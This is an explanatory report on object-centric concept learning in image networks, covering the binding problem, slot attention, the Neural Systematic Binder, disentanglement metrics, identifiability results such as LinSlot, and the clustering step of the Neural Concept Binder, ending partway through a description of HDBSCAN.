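# Neural concept binding: object-centric concepts for explaining and editing networks

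## What concept binding is and why concepts are tied to objects

Neural concept binding is a way of building neural networks for images so that each internal code belongs to one object and describes one property of that object, such as "this object is grey". People can then read the codes and change the ones that are wrong. This is hard to do with an ordinary image network because it spreads what it extracts from a picture over thousands of numbers, and usually no single number represents the colour of a particular object.

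Given an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, a network that lists the concepts present outputs red, blue, cube and sphere. This list is correct, but it also fits an image of a blue cube and a red sphere, because it doesn't record which object has which property. Researchers call the task of keeping that information the binding problem.

More accurate detectors of red or of cubes do not help. Suppose the network uses a vector for each property and describes a scene by adding up the vectors of everything in it. Then

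red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere,

since the order of addition makes no difference. The pairing is gone however good the four vectors are.

### The binding problem in brains and in networks

Velik (2012), in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, traces the binding problem to Gestalt psychology, which looked for the principles people use to group visual features into objects, such as nearness, similarity and movement in the same direction. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron, gave the classic illustration of the problem in the early 1960s. In Velik's extended version, a network has six neurons, two for shape (triangle, square), two for colour (yellow, blue) and two for position (upper, lower). A yellow triangle at the top switches on three neurons, which identify it unambiguously. If a blue square is added at the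 bottom, all six are on, just as they would be for a blue triangle at the top and a yellow square at the bottom.

Neuroscientists have proposed several ways a brain might solve this, and Velik finds a weakness in each. The brain could have one cell for every combination of features, but the number of cells needed would grow with the number of combinations. Neurons for features of the same object could fire in synchrony, but the synchrony recorded in experiments may be a result of binding rather than its cause. Or attention could select one place at a time and join the features there, as the psychologist Anne Treisman proposed. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* gives the sort of evidence she relied on: people are slow to find a blue square among red squares and blue triangles, where no single feature distinguishes it.

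Some neuroscientists doubt that brains have a binding problem. Scholte and de Haan argued in 2025 that visual neurons tend to respond to several features together, so the brain doesn't need to join them. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, responds with illusions in which people combine features incorrectly. In one, red and green dots drift in opposite directions at the centre of a display, while the dots further out have the reverse pairing of colour and direction. People who look at the centre can see the outer dots moving in the same direction as the central dots of the same colour. This error is hard to explain if the brain never represents colour and motion separately.

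In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) describe the problem as a network's inability to "dynamically and flexibly bind information that is distributed throughout the network". They argue that a network's architecture and weights largely determine the routes information takes, and both are fixed once training ends, so the network has little ability to regroup features for a new scene. They divide the problem into segregation (dividing the raw input into objects), representation (keeping the information about each object separate) and composition (using the objects in further inference).

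Greff and colleagues set out requirements for a good representation that explain much of the design of later systems. Information about one object, such as a cube, must stay separate from information about another, such as a sphere. This separation must not depend on the objects' properties, because a system with one place reserved for red things cannot hold two red things. Both objects need the same format so that a program can check whether their colours match. Within each object's code, colour and shape should sit in different places so that one can change without affecting the other. The simplest arrangement Greff and colleagues discuss is a set of slots, with one vector per object.

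They also held that the binding problem is the underlying reason networks generalise worse than people do. They based this on a survey of symptoms rather than an experiment, and later results have complicated it. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that large image networks learn to encode which patches of an image belong to the same object, even without built-in slots. But a network must also match the right colour to the right group of patches. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites studies in which CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, behaves like a bag of words, though it notes that those studies rely mainly on one simple kind of test. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) describes a search task for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from 2025, with targets such as a green T among green Ls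 and red Ts. The model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, which is Rosenblatt's difficulty in a much larger network.

### Objects, attributes and concepts

In this report, an object is a thing in the image that the network should represent as a unit. A general definition is difficult because, as Greff and colleagues point out, what counts as one object depends on the task, and even a tree, a hole or a river is hard to describe formally. An attribute, which many papers call a factor, is a property that varies between objects, such as colour, shape or size.

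A concept is an attribute value that a group of objects shares, such as "grey" or "cube". *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst et al., 2024) adopts an older definition from psychology, "the label of a set of things that have something in common". This definition also covers whole images (a park) and whole objects (a bird), but the paper uses it for attributes of objects, like the colour of the bird. In the example above, "red" is a concept and "colour" is an attribute, and the fact worth preserving is that the cube's colour is red.

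### Continuous and discrete codes

A network can store the cube's colour as a continuous or a discrete code. A continuous code is a vector of real numbers, in which a slightly darker red gives slightly different numbers. A discrete code is a symbol from a finite list, so two shades of red get either the same symbol or different ones.

Continuous codes are easier to learn than discrete ones. Training measures how a small change in each weight would change the error, then makes small changes that reduce it. A continuous code moves a little with every step, whereas a discrete code stays the same and then jumps, which gives training much less information about how to reduce the error. Continuous codes also hold more detail, but people cannot read the numbers directly, and a vector that should hold only colour may carry traces of shape or size that a later classifier comes to rely on. Researchers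 call this hidden information "leakage".

With a discrete code, a person can find out what a symbol stands for by looking at the objects that received it, and a symbolic program can use the symbol directly. A Sudoku solver, for example, works on statements such as "this cell holds a 7", so it can't use a vector that lies fairly close to other sevens until something converts that vector into a digit. However, a symbol loses the variation within its group, and a wrong symbol may be completely wrong rather than slightly off. The compression can be severe. In the experiments of Stammer and colleagues, the continuous code has 2,048 entries and the discrete code has at most 16.

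### Concept bottleneck models

Networks that reason through named concepts existed before anyone tied the concepts to objects. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea and studied it systematically. Their design consists of two functions. The function g turns an image x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the function f turns those values into an answer, so that the whole model is

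ŷ = f(g(x)).

The function f receives information about the image only through ĉ, which is why ĉ is called a bottleneck. In one application, g estimates ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f computes the severity of arthritis from those ten values. Training requires images labeled with both the concepts and the answer. One can train the two functions separately, train f on the predictions of an already trained g, or train both at once on a weighted sum of the answer error and the concept error.

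The design lets people intervene. If a radiologist notices that the model mistook an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite the bone spur value and f will compute a new grade. Because this changes the model's estimate and not the knee, it shows how the model arrives at its answer but is not evidence about what causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues add that interventions are only meaningful if the values that g predicts match the real concepts.

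They found that the bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, the jointly trained version had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, where g predicts 112 attributes such as wing colour, its error rate in identifying the species was 19.9 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for the standard network.

In both tasks, each prediction concerns a single subject, one patient's x-ray or one bird, so a single list of concepts is enough. "Black wing" can only refer to the bird in the picture. When an image contains two objects, the list doesn't record which object each concept describes. If the concept values are plain yes or no, the red cube with the blue sphere produces the same ĉ as the blue cube with the red sphere, and f has to return the same answer for both, however it is trained. No f can then implement the rule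 "the image contains a red cube". A user also can't correct the colour of the cube alone, because the single entry for "red" covers the whole scene.

One could add an entry for every combination (red cube, blue cube, red sphere and so on), but the number of entries grows quickly and each needs labelled examples. Alternatively, g could output graded values and encode the pairing in the decimals, but this would be leakage, and someone reading the list would not find the pairing. Giving each object its own list avoids both problems. Stammer and colleagues accordingly mark concept bottleneck models as lacking object-level concepts in their comparison of methods.

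Another way to explain a network is post-hoc attribution, which doesn't change the network's design. It scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to a given output of a trained model. If the model takes concept codes as input, attribution can score those, so the two approaches can be combined.

### CLEVR and CLEVR-Easy

Most of the evidence on concept binding comes from computer-generated scenes. The original set, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), has 100,000 images, each containing three to ten simple solid objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, has one of eight colours and one of two sizes, and is made of either shiny metal or matte rubber. These fifteen concepts combine to give 96 kinds of object. A program chooses the attributes and positions at random, keeps the objects from intersecting and makes sure that each is at least partly visible.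 The set also includes almost a million questions about the images because it was made to test systems that answer questions about pictures.

CLEVR-Easy is a simpler variant of CLEVR. In *Neural Systematic Binder*, Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) used it to test the system on which the Neural Concept Binder builds. Its objects vary only in shape, colour and position. They are all large and metallic, and they take up more of the frame so that their properties are easy to see.

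Such scenes are useful because the program that draws them keeps a full record of their contents. Researchers can use this record to check whether a code changes with an object's colour but not its shape, which is hard to do with photographs that lack such detailed labels. They can also leave some combinations of properties out of the training data. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, describes a version of CLEVR in which the pairings of colour and shape differ between training and testing. A network that had learned "red cube" as a single concept would have trouble with the new pairings.

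Because the attributes are random, blind guessing gets an object's shape right one time in three, its colour one time in eight, and its size or material half the time. That averages to about 36 per cent over the four attributes of CLEVR and 23 per cent over shape and colour in CLEVR-Easy, so an accuracy of 40 per cent on CLEVR is barely better than chance. High scores also need careful interpretation. Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself, since a hand-written program with knowledge of this small world might do well and still fail on real scenes. The objects stand on a plain background, and the list of attributes is short and fixed in advance.

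### An image's path through the Neural Concept Binder

Wolfgang Stammer, Antonia Wüst, David Steinmann and Kristian Kersting built the Neural Concept Binder at the Technical University of Darmstadt and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, according to the *Neural Concept Binder* project page. Given the image of the red cube and the blue sphere, the system first uses slot attention, in which slots compete for parts of the image, so that ideally the cube gets one slot and the sphere another. Each slot consists of blocks, and each block should hold one attribute of its object. The blocks are continuous vectors at this stage, which Stammer and colleagues call soft binding. In the next step, hard binding, the system compares each block with stored examples obtained earlier by clustering and replaces the vector with the concept symbol of the closest example. A symbol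 such as H5 consists of a letter for the block and a number for the concept. Because the system learned from unlabelled images, someone has to look at the examples behind H5 to give it a name. The cube and the sphere now have separate rows of symbols, so the rows change if the two objects swap colours, whereas the plain list of four words stayed the same. The rows then go to a classifier, which assigns the image to a class, or to a symbolic solver, as in a Sudoku that Stammer and colleagues made with pictures of CLEVR objects in place of digits.

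## Separating objects and their attributes

The symbols that the Neural Concept Binder assigns to the red cube and the blue sphere can only be as good as the slots and blocks they are built from. If one slot covers parts of both objects, their colours mix again. If one block holds both colour and shape, no symbol for that block can stand for "red" alone. Slot attention and the Neural Systematic Binder do the separating. Both learn from unlabelled images, although a theorem implies that no method can identify the true attributes from images alone.

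### One round of slot attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, a component that turns a set of image features into a set of slots. An image network first converts the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch, and adds the position of each patch. The slots start as random draws from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a learned mean and spread. All slots share the same weights, so no slot is specific to cubes or to red things.

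A round begins with three learned linear maps, which turn each slot into a query and each patch into a key and a value. The key serves for comparison with the queries, and the value contains the information that a slot can take from the patch. The dot product of patch i's key and slot j's query, divided by the square root of the length of these vectors, gives a score Mᵢⱼ, or logit, for how well the patch and the slot match. A softmax then turns the logits into shares:

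Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum runs over all slots l, so the shares of each patch add up to 1. The slots therefore compete, because a slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if other slots lose some of theirs. Attention usually applies the softmax over the inputs instead, so several queries can concentrate on the same patch.

The method then divides each slot's shares by their total over all patches and uses the resulting weights to average the patches' values.

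Suppose there are two slots and three patches. The first patch lies on the cube, the second on the border between the cube and the sphere, and the third on the sphere. Their logits for slots 1 and 2 are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), respectively.

| | Patch 1 (cube) | Patch 2 (border) | Patch 3 (sphere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, share | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Slot 2, share | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
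| Slot 1, weight | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Slot 2, weight | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Slot 1's share of the cube patch is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. Its shares of the three patches add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives the weights. Slot 1's update is 0.59 times the value of the cube patch, plus 0.33 times that of the border patch, plus 0.08 times that of the sphere patch.

If slot 2's logit for the cube patch rises from 0 to 4 and slot 1's logits stay the same, slot 1's share of that patch falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and its weights become 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. With ordinary attention, slot 1's weights would not change.

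Dividing by the total keeps a slot that covers a large area from getting a much larger update than one that covers a small object. Locatello and colleagues report that averaging is more stable than summing. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that combines an old state with new input, then computes the new slot from the old slot and the average. Another small network can refine the result.

The experiments use three rounds. In the example, slot 1 contains mostly cube features after one round, so its query should match the cube patches better in the next. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Unlike k-means, slot attention learns how to compare slots with patches and how to update the slots.

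The model learns by reconstructing its input image, without labels for object locations. A decoder turns each slot into its own picture and a mask, the masks determine how the pictures blend, and training reduces the difference between the blend and the original image. The slots have limited capacity, which forces the model to summarise the scene.

Locatello and colleagues compared the resulting masks with the objects' true outlines using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 100 per cent when two groupings of the pixels agree completely and near 0 when they agree only by chance. They excluded the background, so the scores measure how well the model separates the objects from each other. Slot attention scored 98.8 per cent on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the same as IODINE, an earlier and slower probabilistic system. On Multi-dSprites, a set of flat coloured shapes, slot attention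 scored 91.3 per cent and IODINE 76.7. A version that replaced slot attention with an ordinary network producing slots in a fixed order scored only about 60 per cent on both datasets.

### Dividing a slot into blocks

Colour, shape and position may be spread over all the numbers in such a slot, and ARI does not measure how they are arranged. The Neural Systematic Binder (SysBinder) by Singh and colleagues divides each slot into M blocks of d numbers, with 8 blocks of 256 numbers on CLEVR-Easy. It aims to represent each attribute in one block and at most one attribute in each block.

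As in slot attention, each round starts with the slots competing for patches, and each slot receives a weighted average of the patches' values. SysBinder then cuts this average into M equal segments and sends each segment to the block at the same position in the slot. Each block has its own recurrent network, which updates the block using only its previous value and the new segment.

The updated block then passes through a memory of prototypes. Block number m has a memory Cₘ, a table of K learned vectors with one prototype per row, and all slots use the same memory for that block. With s as the block's current vector, the new value is

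s ← softmax(s Cₘᵀ / √d) Cₘ.

The dot products of s with the prototypes give K logits. The softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1, and the new block is the weighted average of the prototypes. With three prototypes and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would be 0.7c₁ + 0.2c₂ + 0.1c₃. A block can only take values that lie between its prototypes, which limits the information it can hold. The experiments use 64 prototypes per block and three rounds. Singh and colleagues inspected the weights and found that blocks usually mix several prototypes, so the code is still continuous, and making it discrete is a separate step.

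SysBinder also learns by reconstruction, but with a different decoder. A separate network first translates the image into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, one for each square of 4 by 4 pixels, so an image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then predicts each token from the tokens before it and from all the blocks. The training loss is the sum of the prediction errors,

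L = Σₗ CrossEntropy(zₗ, oₗ),

where zₗ is the correct token at position l and oₗ is the model's prediction. Cross-entropy is small when the model gives the correct token a high probability.

The transformer receives the blocks as an unordered set, so each block must carry information about its role and the object it belongs to. SysBinder adds a learned marker for the block's number and lets blocks from the same slot exchange information through a one-layer transformer before decoding. Without this step, performance dropped severely and some training runs failed completely.

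To see what the blocks had learned, Singh and colleagues collected the vectors of one block from many images and grouped them by k-means. On CLEVR-Easy, the groups were colours such as blue and green for block 2, shapes for block 3, and positions for block 5. When the researchers swapped the colour blocks of two objects and decoded the result, the objects exchanged colours but kept their other properties.

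### DCI scores

Researchers can easily cherry-pick pictures of clusters and swaps, so they also want numerical scores. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the most common set in 2018, called DCI after its three measures. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) defines disentanglement as the degree to which each part of a code captures at most one attribute, completeness as the degree to which a single part captures each attribute, and informativeness as how much information the code contains about the attributes.

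To compute the scores, Singh and colleagues first match each slot to a real object by the overlap of their outlines. For each attribute, they then train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the attribute's value from the slot. The probes are sets of decision trees, which also measure how much each entry of the slot contributed to the prediction. Adding up these contributions within each block gives a table R with one row per attribute and one column per block.

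A block's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its column of R, after the column is scaled to add up to 1. The entropy measures how evenly the block's importance is spread across the attributes. Its logarithm has the number of attributes as its base, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With three attributes, a block that matters only for colour scores 1, one that matters equally for colour and shape scores 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37, and one that matters equally for all three scores 0.

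Completeness applies the same calculation to a row, with the number of blocks as the base of the logarithm. If only one of eight blocks encodes colour, its completeness is 1. If two blocks encode it equally, the score is 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67. The overall disentanglement and completeness are weighted averages over the columns and rows, respectively. Informativeness is the average accuracy of the probes.

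The scores can differ widely for the same model. For example, a code that mixes all attributes across all blocks can be fully informative and still have disentanglement and completeness near 0. The scores also depend on the probe. *DCI-ES* (2022) points out that informativeness measures the information in a code only if the probe has enough capacity to extract all of it. According to *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), the tree-based version takes a lot of computation and is very sensitive to settings such as tree depth, which some earlier work did not tune. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the probes match.

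### How well SysBinder separates attributes

Singh and colleagues tested SysBinder on CLEVR-Easy and two harder datasets. CLEVR-Hard varies all five properties (colour, shape, position, material and size) and has 137 colours instead of 8. In CLEVR-Tex, objects and backgrounds have textures from 57 materials. They compared SysBinder with IODINE, slot attention and SLATE, an earlier slot model with a transformer decoder.

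SysBinder scored nearly twice as high as these systems on disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard. On CLEVR-Tex, IODINE and slot attention failed altogether, while SysBinder still separated the attributes. It also scored highest on informativeness and on ARI for foreground objects. Singh and colleagues still describe the absolute performance as far from perfect.

The comparison favours SysBinder in one respect. It treated each of the 64 numbers in the other systems' slots as a separate part of the code, but treated each SysBinder block of 128 or 256 numbers as a single part. A system that describes colour with several numbers therefore scores lower on completeness, while SysBinder can use several numbers within a block without lowering its score. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by training IODINE with only as many numbers per slot as SysBinder has blocks,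 and by trying slots of up to 256 numbers. Neither change brought IODINE close to SysBinder, but IODINE with 8 numbers per slot has far fewer numbers to describe each attribute than SysBinder has in a block.

The ablation experiments, all on CLEVR-Easy, reveal more about why the system works. Without the prototype memories, the model segmented objects as well as before and the probes were as accurate, but disentanglement and completeness fell significantly. The information was still in the slot, but it was no longer sorted into blocks. Replacing the transformer with a decoder that draws each slot separately also caused a large drop in both scores. Removing the recurrent networks made all the results worse, including segmentation. Giving all blocks one shared recurrent network made little difference, and sharing the prototype memory as well lowered completeness only moderately. Passing each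 block through the update and the memory separately mattered more than giving each block its own network and memory.

The number of blocks also affected the scores. Although CLEVR-Easy has three attributes, 4 blocks gave low scores, 8 gave much better ones, and 16 gave little further improvement. Singh and colleagues could compare these settings because they had the true attributes, which are needed to compute DCI. Someone with unlabelled images would have to choose the number of blocks without these scores.

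### The impossibility result

Two years before slot attention, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unsupervised learning cannot recover the true attributes without assumptions about both the model and the data. In the paper's setting, an image x is generated from randomly drawn, independent attributes z = (z₁, …, z_d), and the learner is given only x.

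Their theorem applies to any such z with more than one attribute and a probability density that is the product of the attributes' densities. For each such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z but, almost everywhere, changing any one zⱼ changes every entry of f(z). The same images can therefore be described as generated from z or from f(z). A code that separates the attributes in z mixes those in f(z), and no number of images can show which description is right, because both predict the same images.

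For two independent Gaussian attributes with the same spread, f can be a rotation by 45 degrees:

f(z) = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2).

The cloud of points looks the same after rotation, but each new variable mixes both old ones. The theorem also covers distributions that look different after rotation, such as a uniform square, although f is then more complicated.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to colours and shapes in CLEVR, which come from short lists and have no density, but the same difficulty arises. Suppose objects are red or blue and cubes or spheres, with all four combinations equally common. One code records colour and shape. Another records colour and whether the object is "matched", meaning that it is a red cube or a blue sphere. Both codes identify every object, and each has two independent, evenly split entries. But painting a red cube blue changes both entries of the second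 code. People find the first code more natural, but a learning system needs some reason to prefer it.

Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem does not make the task hopeless in practice, since real images may have structure that a model with suitable built-in preferences, called inductive biases, can exploit. To test how well existing inductive biases worked, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, with six settings of the main parameter and 50 random starting points for each. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random start.

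Choosing a good model without labels was also difficult. Settings that scored best on one data set beat a randomly chosen model 80.7 per cent of the time when tested with the same score and data but a new random seed. This fell to 59.3 per cent on different data, and to 54.9 per cent when the score was different too, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which encodes a whole image as one short vector, so these percentages do not apply to slot models. The theorem still applies to the attributes inside a slot, and SysBinder addresses it with inductive biases (separate updates, small memories and a particular decoder). Its experiments show that the memories and the decoder are needed for good separation on CLEVR-Easy, but they are not evidence that the result would be the same on images with different attributes.

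### LinSlot's reply

Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, state assumptions under which the attributes are recoverable. Their starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers have mostly studied in language models and which holds that networks represent a combination of concepts as a sum of vectors. Applied to slots, it means that

slot = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + b + noise,

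where c₁ might be the block for colour, c₂ the block for shape, each f translates a block into a contribution to the slot, and b is a constant vector. Adding vectors lost the pairing of colours and shapes when the sum covered a whole scene. Here each sum covers one object, so there is nothing to confuse.

The assumption already excludes the odd code with "matched" objects. If a slot is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, then

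red cube + blue sphere = red sphere + blue cube,

because each side contains red, blue, cube and sphere once. If a slot is the sum of a colour vector and a "matched" vector, the same reasoning gives

red cube + blue cube = red sphere + blue sphere.

Both equations can only hold if cubes and spheres contribute the same vector, in which case the slots would not record shape at all.

The theorem of Gandhi and colleagues adds several conditions:

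- Each block is independent of the others and follows a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian per concept. Red objects form one cluster of colour vectors and blue objects another, with some variation in redness or blueness inside each. Position has no such natural clusters.
- The functions f are piecewise affine, meaning that each consists of pieces on which it is linear apart from a constant.
- The blocks taken together are no longer than the slot, so that the sum has enough dimensions to keep them apart. The trained models break this condition, since they have 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers (1,536 or 3,072 altogether) and slots of only 192.
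- No attribute has exactly as many concepts as two others multiplied together. With 8 colours and 3 shapes, an attribute with 24 values would violate it.
- The slots are fixed. The theorem takes them as given and is silent on whether they correspond to objects or whether another training run would produce the same ones.

Under these conditions, any two models that fit the slots equally well have the same blocks, except that the blocks may be reordered, shifted or (according to the proof) rescaled. Because the order can differ, the theorem does not establish which block represents "colour", and a person still has to name it.

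The proof relies on an earlier result by Kivva and colleagues, which implies that the individual numbers in the blocks can be recovered up to order, shift and scale. The remaining step is to show that numbers from different attributes cannot end up in the same block. Suppose a block contained some numbers from colour and some from shape. Because colour and shape are independent, every colour cluster would occur with every shape cluster, and the block would need 8 × 3 = 24 clusters. Under the condition on the number of concepts, no block has that many clusters, so the mixed block is impossible.

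This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns arbitrary ways of generating data. A single Gaussian cloud looks the same after a rotation, but a set of separate clusters generally does not. The clusters and the sum are the extra assumptions that Locatello and colleagues called for. Whether these assumptions hold for real slots has to be tested empirically.

#### Testing whether slots are sums

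If each slot is the sum of its object's attribute vectors, the difference between the slots of a blue cube and a red cube should equal the difference between the slots of a blue sphere and a red sphere, because everything but the colour cancels. Gandhi and colleagues call such a difference a delta direction. They generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute of one object, then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare two estimates of the same change. For reference, they also compared changes in different attributes.

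| Images | Slot model | Same change | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Hard | Slot attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

SLATE+ is their improved version of SLATE, and Slot Diffusion and CODA use image generators as decoders. None of these models was trained to favour sums, so the consistent gap is good evidence that slots are roughly additive. But the similarities are well below 1, and most of the effect disappears on MOVi-C, which has rendered objects against natural backgrounds. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that cover too much or too little of an object.

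The number of dimensions the changes occupy also suggests that the sum is only approximate. CLEVR-Hard has two materials, so if the sum were exact, all changes of material would lie along one line and their effective dimension would be 1. They measured 3.2, which is still small compared with the slot's 192 dimensions.

Additivity provides a simple way to edit an image. To turn a red object blue, one subtracts the slot of a different red object from that of an otherwise identical blue one, adds the difference to the slot of the object being edited, and decodes. In Gandhi and colleagues' examples, the object changes colour and keeps its other properties, with both weak and strong decoders. The edit requires a pair of objects that differ in the attribute being edited, but it doesn't require their model of attributes, since the directions exist in ordinary slots.

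#### Block attention and its results

LinSlot finds the blocks by applying the idea of slot attention again within each slot. It projects the finished slot onto 192 learned directions, and the blocks compete for these projections as slots compete for patches, whereas SysBinder cuts the incoming information at fixed places. Each block then goes through its own recurrent network and prototype memory, as in SysBinder, and the process repeats three times.

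The training loss has two parts, the error in reconstructing the image and the distance between each slot and the sum that its blocks produce:

L = L(image) + λ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖,

where ŝᵢ is the slot rebuilt from the blocks and λ sets the weight of the second part. Training runs in two phases. The model first learns slots alone, and only then do the blocks join, with the decoder held constant.

Gandhi and colleagues report that LinSlot had higher disentanglement, completeness and foreground ARI than SysBinder and the plain slot models on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, with less variation between training runs. On CLEVR-Tex, its disentanglement and completeness were about equal to the best competitor's. Its informativeness was below the best on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex, and only a variant that gives the decoder the individual blocks matched the best. When the researchers swapped attributes between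 objects, even SysBinder's best training run had trouble with size on CLEVR-Hard, but both methods swapped attributes correctly on the other two datasets.

The paper's exact scores come from tests of design choices on an unnamed data set. The full system reached 0.97 for disentanglement, 0.73 for completeness and 0.96 for informativeness. Nearly every block was therefore specific to one attribute, but attributes were often spread over more than one block. For comparison, an attribute split evenly over two of eight blocks would score 0.67 for completeness. Without the two-phase training, disentanglement fell to 0.85 and completeness to 0.60, and another combination of training choices collapsed entirely.

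These results limit how much of the model's performance can be attributed to the theorem. The theorem guarantees that a model which fits the slots perfectly will have the right blocks, but not that training will find such a model, and the size of the drop after changing the schedule shows that training matters a great deal. The model that produced the scores also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because of the lengths of its blocks. Gandhi and colleagues argue that the lower variation between runs is consistent with the theory, but it could also come from learning the slots first, which makes the second phase easier. They list a guarantee for slots and blocks together as future work.

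### The number of slots

Everything so far assumes that the number of slots suits the image. SysBinder and LinSlot use 4 slots for CLEVR-Easy scenes, which contain two or three objects. Slot attention allows a different number at test time, because extra slots are drawn from the same distribution, but someone still has to choose that number. Objects share a slot if there are too few, and an object may be split into parts if there are too many. In the Neural Concept Binder, a cube split over two slots would get two rows of symbols, as if it were two objects.

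*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discards unneeded slots. It first runs slot attention with the preset number of slots, then replaces each slot with the nearest of 512 prototypes of whole objects, which were learned from the slots of many images. If several slots have the same prototype, it treats them as pieces of one object and keeps only one. The remaining prototypes are the starting slots for a second run of slot attention, which adjusts them to the image. During this run, *MetaSlot* adds random noise to the image features and reduces the noise to zero over successive rounds, so that the slots can still change their assignments early on.

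On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues started with seven slots and compared MetaSlot with ordinary slot attention in the same system. The ARI rose from 17.2 to 22.4 per cent over the whole image, and from 38.6 to 40.3 over foreground objects. Without the removal of duplicates the foreground score was 38.2, so that step accounts for the foreground gain. Liu and colleagues write that MetaSlot consistently does better, but on synthetic textured scenes the effect depended on the decoder. The foreground score rose from 87.4 to 92.4 with a transformer and fell from 82.7 to 77.6 with a diffusion model.

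MetaSlot can only reduce the number of slots, so the preset number must still be at least as large as the number of objects. It also treats slots with the same nearest prototype as duplicates, which causes a problem for concept binding. In the examples Liu and colleagues show, a prototype corresponds to a kind of object, such as trucks, umbrellas or people. Two people in one photograph may then have the same nearest prototype, and the method would delete one of their slots. The second run might assign both people to the remaining slot or give one of them to a neighbouring slot. For a scene with two red cubes, this would bring back the difficulty that slots were supposed to remove.

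## Turning attribute vectors into discrete concepts

After the Systematic Binder has processed an image, the colour of a red cube is still a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and two red cubes in slightly different light have slightly different vectors. Hard binding replaces each of these vectors with a symbol. The Neural Concept Binder learns its symbols after the encoder (the part that turns images into blocks) has been trained. Several other systems learn the symbols and the encoder together, which is harder.

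### Building the retrieval corpus

To begin the second stage, Stammer and colleagues run the trained encoder on a set of unlabelled images and collect the slots. Some slots cover only background, and their vectors would form clusters unrelated to objects. To exclude these slots, the experiments use images with one object each and keep only the slot with the highest attention value. On 2,000 such images, this rule agreed with the objects' true outlines 99.45 per cent of the time. Another option is to keep every slot whose highest attention value exceeds a threshold, but a good threshold is hard to find.

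The next step clusters the vectors of each block separately. If block 8 encodes colour, its vectors should form one cluster for red objects, another for blue objects, and so on. Clustering whole slots would require a cluster for every kind of object, or 96 for CLEVR. Clustering shape, colour, size and material separately requires only 3 + 8 + 2 + 2 = 15.

The system isn't given the number of clusters in advance, so it needs a clustering method that can determine the number from the data. Stammer and colleagues chose HDBSCAN, which finds regions of closely packed points separated by sparser regions. Older density methods require the user to set one distance below which points count as neighbours. As *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) explains, HDBSCAN instead looks for clusters that persist over many distances, so it can find a tight cluster and a loose one in the same data.

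HDBSCAN first gives each point a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and is therefore small in crowded regions. It then replaces the ordinary distance d(P, Q) between two points with the mutual reachability distance, which *sOPTICS* (2024), a paper on finding groups of galaxies, writes as

d_reach(P, Q) = max{core(P), core(Q), d(P, Q)}.

A stray point has a large core distance, so it is far from every other point by this measure and can't easily link two groups.

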